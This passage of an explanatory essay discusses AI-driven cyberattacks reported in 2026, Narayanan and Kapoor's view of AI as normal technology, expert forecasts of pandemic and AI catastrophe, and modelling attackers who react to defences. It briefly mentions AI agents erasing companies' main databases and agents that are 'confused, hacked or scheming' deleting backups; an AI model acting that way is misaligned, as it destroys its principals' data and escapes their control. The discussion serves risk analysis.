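Deliberate attackers use similar agents. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* concerns software originally designed to test an organisation's own defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that pairing this software with cheap AI models lets attackers work faster, search exhaustively and learn at once from each failure. The weaknesses it exploits are not new, but an attacker can now take minutes to find a forgotten password that might have gone unnoticed for years.

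Earlier reports were more reassuring. In September, software makers were fixing faults at a record rate, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November, experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). These reports don't necessarily contradict the later finding, because victims take time to discover and report attacks, but they do show how quickly a record of attacks can go out of date.

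In the simple model, cheap agents increase the number of attackers and each one's chance of success, but don't change the fraction of a system's ordinary behaviour that is harmful. The NCSC thinks standard security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, so most of them depend on victims neglecting known precautions. It also thinks the current tools are noisy and easy to detect.

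### Ordinary safeguards and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this is broadly the right way to see AI risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet and treat accidents and misuse as problems for familiar institutions. They don't expect training a model to be safe to stop determined attackers, because whether a request is harmful depends on context the model doesn't have. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for an advertisement or a fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud whoever wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor would likewise guard against biological weapons mainly by controlling the purchase of materials.

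They expect accidents to be easier to control when people can trace the harm to a product. A car maker quickly loses customers if its brakes fail, while researchers still argue about how much harm social media does. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled whether it would. Because of this uncertainty, they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm, including unforeseen ones.

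The incidents of 2026 partly support them. Stolen passwords and missing restrictions were central to most of the damage, and society absorbed all of it. A restriction that stops an agent from deleting backups works whether the agent is confused, hacked or scheming.

Their account is less convincing on how cautiously people adopt AI. Like Garfinkel, they expect a badly flawed system to fail in less important work before anyone trusts it with important decisions. Yet companies have given AI agents enough access to erase the companies' own main databases. They also argue that powerful AI often favours defenders, who can search their own systems for faults first. Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects it to favour attackers in the short term, because organisations can't yet trust AI to defend them without supervision. Resilience based on past damage may also not be enough for harm that leaves nobody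 able to recover.

### Estimates where there is no record

No catastrophe in modern times has killed a tenth of humanity within a few years, so estimates of the likelihood of such an event depend on judgement. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at a conference in Oxford how likely various disasters were before 2100. The table gives the median answers. Molecular nanotechnology means hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom.

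| Cause | At least 1 million deaths | At least 1 billion deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |

Survey participants thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but an engineered one was 40 times as likely to cause extinction. Evolution favours germs that spread, and killing every host would not help them do so, but a designer could aim for both spread and deadliness. The survey was informal, and experts on one risk were often amateurs on the others, so how participants ranked the two kinds of pandemic is more informative than the numbers they gave.

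The philosopher Toby Ord gave a similar ranking in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential) in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes and 1 in 6 from human ones. His figures were 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 30 for engineered ones. Human survival supports the low natural figures. Our species has lasted about 2,000 centuries, which by the rule of three puts the natural risk of extinction below about 1 in 670 per century, although only a species that survived could make this calculation. No comparable evidence limits the estimate for engineered pandemics, which covers both laboratory escapes and deliberate releases.

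In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave an engineered germ a 0.8% chance of causing one by 2100 and a natural germ about the same. The experts gave the engineered germ a 3% chance and the natural germ 1%. The median estimates for a catastrophe caused by AI were 2.1% among the superforecasters and 12% among the experts. Months of debate hardly brought the groups closer together.

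Neither the superforecasters nor the experts have a record of correctly predicting catastrophes, and both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and tests suggested that it already could. If governments and companies also adopted strict safeguards, the estimate fell to 0.4%, which would remove nearly all of the added risk.

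### Adversaries who react to defences

Gerald Brown and Tony Cox argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that even a long and accurate record can mislead when attackers respond to what defenders do. Engineers usually estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying the probability of an event by the probability that it does damage and by the size of the damage. US agencies had applied the same method to terrorism, but terrorists, unlike storms, can respond to a risk assessment by striking somewhere else.

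Suppose a city has two fuel depots and one crew that can prevent any harm at the depot where it is stationed. A disaster would kill 100 people at the first depot and 60 at the second, and nine out of ten past disasters happened at the first. If the disasters are accidental fires, the city should station the crew at the first depot, which leaves an expected loss of 0.1 × 60 = 6 deaths per fire. If they are attacks, and the attackers can see where the crew is, they will go to the second depot and kill 60 people every time, ten times the loss calculated from the record.

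The city can reduce deaths from attacks by moving the crew secretly and at random. If the crew spends 62.5% of its time at the first depot, an attack on either depot kills 37.5 people on average, so attackers gain nothing from choosing between them. But under the same schedule, a fire would also kill 37.5 people on average, instead of 6. A defender who faces both has to decide how much safety from accidents to give up for protection against attacks.

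Attackers may also know things that analysts don't. If one of ten doors is unlocked and an analyst doesn't know which, the analyst may give an intruder a one-in-ten chance of getting in. But an intruder who has watched the building will succeed every time, and one who hasn't may never try, so most attacks are made by people with good information. Brown and Cox therefore recommended modelling an intelligent opponent's choices instead of assigning fixed probabilities to them.

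After September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that nobody could force open from the cabin. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain. Records of past hijackings had given good reasons for the stronger doors, which may well have prevented more hijackings, but those records could not show what someone already in the cockpit would do with such a door.

In 2010, Barry Ezell and colleagues argued that probability estimates for terrorism remain useful alongside models of an opponent's choices. The models suit targets and methods, which attackers can change, while probability estimates suit things they can't change, such as how far a gas spreads or how many computers install the same update. Accidents are often the best evidence about those things.
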